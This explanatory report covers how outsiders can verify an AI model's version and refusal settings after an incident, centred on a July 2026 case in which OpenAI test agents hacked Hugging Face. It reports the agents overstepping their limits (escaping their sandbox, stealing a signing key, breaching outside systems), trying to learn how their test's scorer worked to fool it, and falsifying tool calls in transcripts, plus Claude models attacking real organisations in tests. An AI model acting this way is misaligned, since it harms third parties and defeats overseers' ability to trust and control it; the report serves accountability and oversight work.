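# Third-party verification of AI model configurations and refusal settings after an incident

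## What a model configuration consists of and who can observe it

Third-party verification of a model configuration means establishing, from outside the company that developed an AI model, which version was running at a given time and which restrictions applied to it. The need usually arises after an incident. An agent is a language model connected to command lines, browsers or other software so that it can carry out long tasks by itself. If an agent breaks into someone else's systems, the victim will want to know what it was, and so may insurers, regulators and other companies that use the same model. The developer can often tell them, but it has an interest in the answer, so outsiders look for evidence that does not rest on its word alone.

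In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced the question of which model was behind the agents that had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the model, even though the company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. Hugging Face thought the agents ran on a framework built for security research, but it could not tell whether they used a commercial model that somebody had tricked into complying or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test. The announcement named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model's name reveals only a small part of how it behaves.

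### The layers of a configuration

A configuration is everything that determines a model's behaviour in a run. Its main part is the checkpoint, one saved set of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers save many checkpoints, and one product name can cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), for example, presents GPT-5.6 as a family of three, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Programmers can request a model by an alias or a snapshot. An alias is a name whose target can change, so the same alias may lead to different weights in June and in July, while a snapshot is a name tied to one fixed version. If a log contains only an alias, identifying the checkpoint also requires a record of where the alias pointed that day.

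Refusal training changes the model's weights so that the model itself declines certain requests. An operator cannot switch this behavior off during use. A cleverly worded prompt may get around it, but removing it requires a different checkpoint.

The system prompt is the standing text that an operator places before a conversation, and it can make a model safer. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the published account of how it tested the model), Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did when programmers accessed it directly with no system prompt.

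The harness is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory and runs it as an agent. It can contain its own safeguards. For example, OpenAI's coding product Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. After the July intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that this tendency can fall to less than one percent of the baseline when the model runs with the production Codex harness and system prompt. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, a hundredfold difference without retraining is a good reason for an investigator to examine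 the harness and prompt as well as the checkpoint.

A configuration also includes a reasoning budget, which limits how much text a model may generate for itself while working on a problem, and sampling settings, which control how random the output is. OpenAI gave its agents a range of budgets, some far larger than any its customers can buy, and agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the unauthorised message board they used to coordinate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to agents with very large budgets. An investigator who reran the same checkpoint and prompt with a customer's budget might see nothing unusual.

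A model's configuration also includes its tools and network access, where it is easiest to see how the declared configuration (what the records list as set) can differ from the effective configuration (what was in force during the run). OpenAI's test environment gave the agents no direct internet access, but it let them install software packages from a server called Artifactory. The agents found flaws in Artifactory and reached the internet through it, so the effective network setting was open even though the declared setting was still "closed".

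Safety classifiers are separate systems that screen a model's inputs or outputs, and an operator can turn them off without changing the model. Cyber Security News reports that the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol evaluate output as the model generates it, can pause generation, and can pass a flagged passage to a larger reasoning model for review. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards on Fable 5 have the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answer queries on some topics, and they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. *Behold Mythos!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, adds that the user gets a message about the switch and that these classifiers can also be set to refuse outright. An investigator therefore cannot assume that the model a customer requested wrote every reply in a session.

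Exemptions for particular accounts form the outermost layer. OpenAI says that approved defenders get fewer classifier refusals under GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted security professionals. The Next Web lists the conditions of a later programme, Daybreak, as identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestation. When two customers send the same request to the same checkpoint in the same minute, one may therefore get an answer while the other is refused. An accurate general statement about the model's safeguards would not describe either customer's session.

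### What "reduced refusals" can mean

OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the models behind the intrusion had run "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", a phrase that could mean at least three things.

The configuration could be a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply without the usual refusals. Such versions are a normal part of development, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several helpful-only snapshots among the models that Anthropic tested. A helpful-only model has different weights from the released version, so the checkpoint file and the training records would contain evidence of it. Its behaviour should also provide evidence, since it would comply with requests that the released version declines under the same prompt.

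It could also mean that the system prompt was changed or missing. In that case, the weights are the same as in the released product, and the evidence is the text of the prompt, which should appear in a complete transcript (the stored record of an agent's prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results).

A classifier that somebody switched off is harder to trace. The weights and the prompt can be the same as in ordinary service. The only traces are a setting in the system that serves the model and the lack of blocked replies and classifier log entries. An empty log is weak evidence that the classifier was off, because a classifier that ran and found nothing would also leave one. But if the transcripts are full of working exploits, it is hard to believe that the classifier ran and found nothing.

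Switching off the classifiers leaves refusal training in place. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* describes a commercial example in which users of the Daybreak Blue tier get GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level guardrails. Sol can still refuse some requests that have both defensive and offensive uses. The Daybreak Red tier offers models trained specifically for security work, so their weights differ from Sol's.

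In the July case, later reports clarified the phrase only partly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that neither of the two main models was helpful-only and that Sol's cyber classifiers were off. OpenAI's technical report adds that the production system prompts and auto-review were missing. It is still uncertain how much refusal training the other model, an unreleased research model, had. OpenAI redacted some of what the investigators had written about its training, and the technical report lists "model training" among the production safeguards that research workloads often lack. The investigators also needed Sol for their own analysis. According to a footnote, OpenAI supplied it in two forms, one without cyber classifiers and one described as a "rail-free version", but the footnote does not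 explain how they differed. Including the ordinary product, there were three configurations under the same model name.

### Why developers test without safeguards

Developers routinely evaluate models with safeguards removed, and doing so is not a sign of misconduct. They want to know the most a model can do because that determines which safeguards it needs before release. If a classifier blocks half the tasks in a hacking test, the score understates what the model can do. OpenAI gives this reason for running ExploitGym, the test from which its agents escaped, without production classifiers.

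A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards and refusals in place can miss what the model is able to do. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber evaluations without safeguards, and comparable to it with them. Tests with safeguards alone would have shown hardly any change. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a helpful-only version to test whether the model could run an autonomous influence campaign, which the fully trained model refused to do. The helpful-only version fell well short.

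A developer keeps several variants of the same model in use at once, some with far fewer restrictions than the public one. An evaluation mode (a configuration for testing, often with safeguards removed) may share its model name with the commercial service, so a verifier may not be able to identify the configuration from the name alone. Anthropic makes the distinction public by giving the variants separate names. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Internal test variants need not have a public name.

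### What three kinds of host can see

Outside the model, the evidence is spread over organisations that each see a different part of the run.

The affected platform is the organisation whose systems the agents acted on. It can see incoming traffic, the credentials the agents used, the commands that ran on its machines and the files left behind. These records can be extensive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, and matched them with logs from its own platform. These records show what the agent did, but not how the model was configured. The prompt, the reasoning budget and the classifiers were on somebody else's computers, and a successful attack could have come from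 a jailbroken model, a helpful-only model or a model whose classifiers were off.

A compute host rents out machines or containers without operating the model. It can see which customer rented a machine, when the machine ran, and where it sent data. In July, the agents took over a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and launched attacks from it, so Modal carried the attack traffic while the model ran elsewhere. A compute host may also rent out processors on which a customer runs its own model. The host could then see heavy use of those processors without knowing which checkpoint was loaded.

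The inference host runs the model and returns its outputs. It receives each request, so it sees the system prompt, the settings and the account, and it usually knows which classifiers it applied. It learns what a tool did only from the result the harness sends back. An inference host that is not the developer may have received the weights as a finished file, without knowing how they were trained.

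The table shows the layers on one axis and the hosts on the other. It assumes that each organisation has only one role and keeps detailed logs, but many do not.

| Layer | Affected platform | Compute host | Inference host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Weak hints from behaviour | Perhaps files on disk, if unencrypted | Yes, by name or file |
| Refusal training | No | No | Indirectly, through the checkpoint |
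| System prompt | Only if the agent leaks it | Only by inspecting a customer's machine | Yes |
| Harness | Partly, from patterns and leftover files | Yes, if it runs there and the host may look | Partly, from the form of requests |
| Reasoning budget and sampling | No | At most, total processor time | Yes |
| Tools and network access | Connections that reach it | Network flows and container settings | Tools offered to the model, not their true reach |
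| Safety classifiers | No | No | Yes, for those it runs |
| Account exemptions | No | No | Yes, for its own accounts |

Most of the answers about refusals are in the right-hand column. In July OpenAI was the developer, inference host and harness operator, and the published accounts mention no other organisation with its own record of the settings.

### Four claims that need separate proof

METR, which evaluates AI models and employs two of the July investigators, wants independent inquiries after such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, METR's questions include which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Suppose a developer replies that a certain checkpoint carried out the attack with its classifiers off, and that no other model was involved. The reply contains four claims, and strong evidence for one may not support the others.

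The easiest thing to prove is that the model existed, since the developer can produce the checkpoint or a dated record of it. This establishes very little, because the developer has many checkpoints.

An investigator needs records from the run itself to establish that the model had these settings. A configuration file shows only the intended settings, so the investigator also needs evidence that the system applied the file, such as a classifier log or stored requests containing the prompt in question.

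Showing that the model produced these outputs requires linking its responses to the events on the victim's machines. Hugging Face's reconstruction tied the events to an agent but not to the model behind it. Transcripts provide evidence from the model's side, but they can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. The cases they found were small experiments and were easy to spot.

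Transcripts from the known participants cannot prove that nothing else took part. Proving that requires a complete list of everything that could have acted and a reason to exclude each of the others. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and still could not rule out that other models accounted for a small fraction of the activity. The Next Web reports that OpenAI denies GPT-5.6-Cyber played any part in the intrusion. The denial may well be correct, but to check it, an outsider would need to know where that model was running during those days, which Hugging Face's logs could not establish.

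### Hashes and digital signatures

Almost every method for proving such claims uses two cryptographic tools. The first is the hash function, which computes a short string from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing one bit produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two organisations can therefore compare hashes to find out whether they hold the same checkpoint, without showing each other their weights.

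A hash can also show that a configuration file has not changed since a given date. The developer publishes the file's hash on that date, and anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and compare the two. However, if the file can have only a few possible contents, such as "classifiers on" and "classifiers off", an outsider can hash each possibility and see which one matches. To keep the setting private until the file is released, the developer can add a long random string before hashing and reveal the string along with the file.

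A hash depends on a file's exact bytes, so it detects any change, even one with little effect. If an inference host stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, the hash changes completely even though the model may behave almost as before. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the prompt, the harness or the classifiers, so each of those needs its own hash. And a matching hash on a stored file doesn't show that any machine loaded that file. Remote attestation (a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of what software a distant machine has loaded) is meant to provide that evidence.

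The July incident showed what can go wrong when a system identifies software by name instead of by hash. Agents caused Artifactory to store their own software image under the name of a trusted one. Anyone who then requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version, though OpenAI found no evidence that anyone did. A machine that compared the hash of the image it received with the expected hash would have detected the swap.

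Digital signatures also provide evidence of who vouches for a file. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign a message, the signer's software computes the message's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, and forging one without the private key is not practical. A signed log entry is therefore good evidence that someone with the private key approved its wording. The entry can still be false, and the person who signed it can have stolen the key. On 13 July the agents obtained the key with which Artifactory signed its administrator credentials. They then issued themselves administrator credentials, which Artifactory accepted because the signatures were valid.

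## How the models behind the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion were identified

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. By then it had closed the holes in its data-processing system, brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement, but it still could not identify the model responsible from its log of 17,000 events. It raised two possibilities, a jailbroken commercial model and an unrestricted downloadable one, but both turned out to be wrong.

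The agents' methods help explain why the models behind them were hard to identify. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents sent many of their requests through public services, such as a website for testing web requests and another that takes screenshots of pages. They used a public dataset on Hugging Face to control the machines they had broken into. A script on those machines fetched new commands from the dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. A defender who traces this traffic reaches services that anyone can use, and the commands don't include a model name.

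Some clues pointed to OpenAI. The agents had reached the internet through OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the server's hostname appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. Wijk and colleagues, the three investigators from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, also found that Hugging Face had rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But the hostname alone would have been a poor basis for accusing OpenAI. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, so its servers could appear in the logs for ordinary reasons, and an outside attacker could have hijacked one of them to use as a relay.

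### The link between the two investigations

OpenAI did not suspect its own involvement either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of its monitoring tools flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, which came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended several days earlier, and at first OpenAI saw no connection between the two.

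OpenAI's security staff discovered that agents had been storing files in someone's account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Simon Willison, a programmer who reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, notes that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the intrusion. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had turned up the same Organization 1 account and OpenAI's Artifactory hostname.

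It is very unlikely that an unrelated attacker held the same credentials, used the same storage account and passed through the same OpenAI server, all within a few days. Each match alone, however, could be explained by an unrelated attacker. The agents had collected 14 working Hugging Face tokens from a public dataset, so someone else could have found the same ones, and OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials were among them. The login for the Organization 1 account had also leaked in a public archive of pasted text. The hostname belonged to OpenAI, but an attacker could have hijacked the server and used it as a relay.

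The three matches identified an organisation but could not show which model was running or how OpenAI had set it up. Everyone depended on OpenAI's records of its own tests for that information. The SANS Internet Storm Center called Hugging Face's account the victim's view in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, and wrote that OpenAI filled in the part Hugging Face couldn't.

Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion: A Technical Timeline of the July 2026 Incident* (full title from Willison's note, 2026), on 27 July, according to the security company Elastic. In the opening, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says it sorted the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face attributes the attack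 to "a combination of OpenAI models", the same words OpenAI had used six days earlier, and OpenAI says it contributed to the post-mortem. The timeline is strong evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but it therefore adds hardly any evidence about which models they ran on.

The agents' motive was similarly hard to determine from the victim's machines. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on their test and had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most of them already had a way to work out the answers and hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both motives would produce much the same searches through private data.

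### How the description of the models changed

OpenAI described the models several times over the following weeks, and METR and Redwood added a description of their own.

| Date | Who | The main model | Refusals and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Unknown | Jailbroken, or never restricted |
| 21 July | OpenAI | An "even more capable pre-release model", alongside GPT-5.6 Sol | "Reduced cyber refusals" for all the models; no production classifiers |
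| 28 July | OpenAI | An internal research prototype, never intended for release | Nothing new |
| 26 August | OpenAI | An internal research model "comparable in scale" to Sol | No production cyber safeguards, system prompts or auto-review; Sol "without classifiers and with reduced safeguards" |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood | A highly persistent internal model, behind about 95% of the attacking agents | Neither model helpful-only; Sol's cyber classifiers off |

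"Pre-release" was the term most likely to mislead, because many readers would take it to mean a product about to go on sale. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) used the term the same day. A week later, OpenAI said that the model was a research prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. A company about to buy access to OpenAI's next model would react very differently to these two descriptions.

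The correction covers only the attack on Hugging Face. In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The two statements are consistent, but the list of models involved depends on whether it covers events after 13 July. The period that OpenAI set for Wijk and colleagues ended on that date, so they could not check OpenAI's account of the later attack.

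The two comparisons with Sol are also compatible. "Scale" usually refers to a model's size or the computing power behind it, and a model no larger than Sol can still be better at hacking because of its training. OpenAI writes that it trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and that only a few of its staff used it.

OpenAI's later description of the refusal settings was longer but not much clearer. On 21 July, it said that all the models had "reduced cyber refusals". In August, it wrote that Sol had run "without classifiers and with reduced safeguards". The reduced safeguards might be only the missing system prompt and auto-review, which OpenAI mentions elsewhere in the report, or they might include a change to Sol itself. Wijk and colleagues rule out the extreme case, a helpful-only model, but their reason in Sol's case is that the product is publicly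 deployed. OpenAI also had a "rail-free" Sol, which it later lent to the investigators, so the name does not establish that the July test used the same checkpoint as customers do.

The main model has four names. It was called the pre-release model in July and the internal-only research model in OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1 in the summary it published the same day as the report, and METR and Redwood call it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The descriptions overlap enough to leave little doubt that all four names refer to the same model, but OpenAI did not publish a hash or a snapshot name with any of them.

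OpenAI also does not say which checkpoint ran in the July test, or whether "the model" was more than one checkpoint. It refers to a family of research models, whose workloads it had reportedly shut down by 23 July, and to another checkpoint from that family, which it identified and shut down on 29 July. If OpenAI later gave an investigator a file and said it was the model, the investigator would have no published value to compare it with.

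### The estimate of 95 and 5 percent

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol. They worked mainly from transcripts of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search for the Artifactory folder that the agents had turned into their main message board. The search found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol.

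That is a split of roughly 90 to 10 among all 1,200 agents that used the board, but only about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. If 5% of those 700 ran on Sol, about 35 Sol agents joined the attack. That is fewer than a third of the Sol agents on the board, compared with about 60% of the research model's agents. These figures are rough, but they fit OpenAI's statement that it trained the research model to persist and to collaborate. The difference may also be because the Sol agents had smaller budgets or ran at quieter times.

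The investigators also checked whether their dataset was missing any agents. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each one. It found the exact command that wrote 93 of the messages. For six more it found the probable author but not the command, and one message remained unexplained. If agents outside the dataset had written 5% of all the messages, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. A third model is therefore unlikely to have written much of what was on the board.

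The check had limits beyond the gaps and false entries in the transcripts. It would not detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. OpenAI supplied the transcripts already sorted by model. It had also locked away the research model, so the investigators couldn't run that model to see whether it behaved as the transcripts suggested. The AI agent that traced the messages ran on Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The ExploitGym experiments also seem to have included other models, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out a small contribution from them.

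Sol's 5% share is a poor measure of what it did. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent reproduced the exploit that let agents run commands on Hugging Face's production machines. It used the exploit to get temporary credentials from a different machine, though Hugging Face's systems denied its attempts to go much further. Another Sol agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Sol's small share may matter more to OpenAI's customers than the other 95%, because they use Sol and will probably never use the research model. Their version has different settings, so how reassured they should be depends on how much those settings change the model's behavior.

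### What each party saw for itself

The claims about the July models have very unequal support from outside OpenAI.

| Claim | What outsiders saw | What they took on OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|
| The agents were OpenAI's | Hugging Face had matching credentials, a hostname and a storage account; METR and Redwood read the agents' commands and reasoning | Very little |
| Nearly all of them ran on two models | Transcripts, and messages traced to them | The sorting of transcripts by model |
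| The research model was not meant for release | Nothing that would settle it | All of it |
| The research model was not helpful-only | The agents' reasoning, which fits either answer | How OpenAI had trained the model |
| Sol's cyber classifiers were off | Long stretches of exploit work in the transcripts | The setting itself |

Wijk and colleagues mark some of these differences in their wording. They write that OpenAI "stated" that the research model was not intended for production and "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted. They add that they noticed no sign of redaction. They describe it as "our understanding" that the research model was not helpful-only, which is weaker wording than they use for what they found in the transcripts.

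The transcripts could not have shown whether the research model had refusal training. Some agents recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, expressed some doubt and carried on. A helpful-only model might behave this way, but so might one with ordinary refusal training that its developer had also trained never to give up. Testing the research model with plainly harmful requests might have shown which it was, but nobody outside OpenAI could do this.

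There is better circumstantial evidence that Sol's classifiers were off. When the investigators began using Sol to analyse the transcripts, its cyber classifiers interfered with their work until OpenAI gave them access to Sol without the classifiers. Sol agents had produced the same kind of material for days during the test.

The METR and Redwood report, by Wijk and colleagues, was published on the same day as OpenAI's, and the two are not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues worked from data that OpenAI gave them, and OpenAI based its own report partly on their findings. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Where the two reports agree on a setting, both may be relying on what OpenAI's staff said.

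The security company CrowdStrike could in principle provide further evidence. OpenAI says it engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, and that CrowdStrike was among the experts it retained to assist its lawyers. OpenAI does not report CrowdStrike's conclusions separately, so an outsider cannot tell whether CrowdStrike examined the model settings or only the intrusion.

### Whether production safeguards would have flagged the activity

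OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the July configuration was unusually dangerous and customers have less reason to worry. This claim was outside METR's and Redwood's scope, so the evidence for it is almost entirely OpenAI's own, and it is stronger for some safeguards than for others.

The claim is easiest to believe for the classifiers. OpenAI reports that they would have flagged the high-risk output from ExploitGym. ExploitGym tasks involve writing exploits, so a working cyber classifier should flag the assigned task as well as the attack. Wijk and colleagues also thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But the test could not have served its purpose with the classifiers on, so the claim is more useful for judging what would happen if a customer tried the same thing with the ordinary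 product than for judging whether OpenAI could have run this test safely.

When Hugging Face began to analyse its logs, it sent the attack commands to commercial models, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that the guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on its own machines. It did not name the providers, so this isn't direct evidence about OpenAI's classifiers. But a classifier that also flags defenders is of little help in recognising an attack, even if it flags nearly everything the attacker does.

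After the incident, OpenAI measured a large drop in infrastructure compromise with a production harness and system prompt, but its account names two different harnesses. It first reports a drop of more than 100-fold with the ChatGPT harness. A few pages later, it reports a result below one percent of the baseline with the Codex harness. The figures are consistent, but ChatGPT is a general assistant and Codex is a coding tool. OpenAI may have tested both, or one of the passages may name the wrong product. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to ask OpenAI which explanation is correct.

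They would have to ask for much more, since OpenAI gives neither absolute rates nor the number of runs. Its baseline used the "more lightweight, generic" prompts it gives research models, so the figure compares a full production setup with a fairly bare one. "Can drop" might also describe the best result rather than the average.

OpenAI does not say which model it tested either. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model, and it told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not access that model. So OpenAI must have run the test within a few days of discovering the incident, made an exception, or used a different model. If it used Sol, the result does not directly apply to the research model, which ran 95% of the attacking agents. The research model never had a production configuration, so running it "with production safeguards" would be a combination that OpenAI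 had no plans to offer anyone.

Even a true hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. About 700 agents joined it, and a hundredth of that is seven. Seven might have been enough, since a single agent found the working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and devised the first successful exploit the next morning. But with so few agents on the message board, each would have had less to learn from the others, and there might have been no attack at all. The rate OpenAI measured can't settle this, because it came from separate runs, while the July agents kept drawing one another into the attack.

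OpenAI tested auto-review, the mode in which a second model checks risky tool calls, on recordings from the incident. It reports that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Because these were the agents' real actions, this is better evidence than a newly built test. However, the recordings cannot show what the agents would have done after the first block, and these agents had spent days finding ways around obstacles. OpenAI also does not report how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions. In Codex, auto-review can also pass a decision to the user, but a test with tens of thousands of parallel agents has no user present to make it.

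OpenAI also has a system that reads agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company says the version deployed after the incident, and in place by August, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI had used such monitoring mostly on its internal coding work and not on research tests like ExploitGym.

An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

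## Where a developer's own configuration records fail

Almost everything outsiders know about the settings of the July models comes from OpenAI's records of its own tests. Such records are more likely to be wrong or incomplete by mistake than to be falsified, and nothing published about the incidents of summer 2026 suggests that any were falsified. For example, an engineer may record a setting that never took effect, or a company may lose track of a model that is still running.

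### Settings that never took effect

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

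Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in an invented network. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, knew this until the review in July.

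An investigator who had only the prompt would have concluded that the models could not have affected a real company, and the transcripts might have reinforced that mistake. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It first reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model's reasoning about the simulation matches the prompt, but it is poor confirmation because Anthropic had told the model at the start that it was in a simulation.

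Someone could have gotten better evidence by testing the network itself, for example by trying to open an outside connection from one of the test machines before the first run. Anthropic writes that checking every access path in advance, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic also reports that the models ran without its usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only. Outsiders have to take this on trust, as they would have had to take the statement about internet access. This report is probably more reliable, though, because Anthropic trains the models and operates the classifiers, whereas the network fault was in a contractor's environment.

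Ordinary commercial service can also differ from what the developer intended. In 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic attributes the problem to infrastructure bugs in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, and admits that finding and fixing them took longer than it would have liked. A customer's log from those weeks would presumably show the right model name next to the faulty answers. If an agent had caused damage during that period, rerunning the same model with the recorded settings might not have reproduced what it did.

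### Records split between a developer and its contractor

In the tests at Irregular, Anthropic chose the model, wrote the prompt and decided which safeguards to leave out. Irregular supplied the environment and invented the scenarios. In one scenario, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Foreseeing the danger required knowing both that the name was in use and that the network was open.

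It is still unclear who was responsible for the network setting. Anthropic describes the cause as both a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a misconfiguration, which are different errors. If the companies misunderstood each other, Irregular may have set up exactly the network it thought Anthropic wanted, and the evidence would be in their emails and specifications. If somebody meant to close the network and left it open, the evidence would be in the machines' settings and change history. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes internet access as "unintentionally made available" but doesn't say by whom. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible way to prevent a repeat, but an investigator still wouldn't know whose records to request.

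Meta had a similar incident with its model Muse Spark. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) provisionally puts it in the same category as Anthropic's, with a warning about the sourcing. Meta confirmed that its evaluator had misconfigured something. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The article cites OpenAI and Anthropic as saying that developers switch off safeguards in these tests, but this doesn't establish how Meta had set up its own model. Meta would have the record of its model's safeguards, and Irregular that of the network.

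Irregular was also the only company that could count the incidents across all its customers, since each developer knows only about its own tests. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company's account of its investigation did not give a total. Irregular had earlier declined to say whether there were incidents beyond those the three developers announced. Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. An outsider can't tell from a customer list and three announcements whether a fourth developer was affected, and a contractor may have promised its customers confidentiality.

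Splitting the records this way makes it easy to mix up incidents. ITPro wrote that all the incidents revealed so far had involved Irregular's environment, but the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own environment. OpenAI's models had separate incidents at Irregular, and CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that Irregular tested. Anyone who asks OpenAI how Sol was configured "during the incident" therefore has to say which incident, because a different company ran the test environment in each case.

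### Transcripts that leave things out

Wijk and colleagues, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, needed three visits to OpenAI to get a reasonably complete set of transcripts. On the first two, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. A search like this mostly finds agents that took part, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many stayed out. OpenAI did not supply the larger set, transcripts of agents that had used the message board, until the third visit in mid-August, which brought the total to about 1,300.

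The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit. They first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. A reader outside OpenAI would have had trouble catching the mistake.

Wijk and colleagues report that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but the dataset contains only a bit over 90% of that activity because most of the transcripts are missing a little of what the agent did. Some of the gaps come from resets of the containers in which the agents worked, and an unknown number of transcripts break off early. These gaps may not be random. A reset is a natural moment for a changed setting to take effect, so an investigator checking configurations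 would especially want to see what happened around it.

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. They gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and some runs lasted for days. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. The estimates were good enough to follow the general course of the attack but would be less useful for a question about settings. If an engineer had closed a network path or switched on a filter during a run, an investigator would need exact times to tell which actions came before the change.

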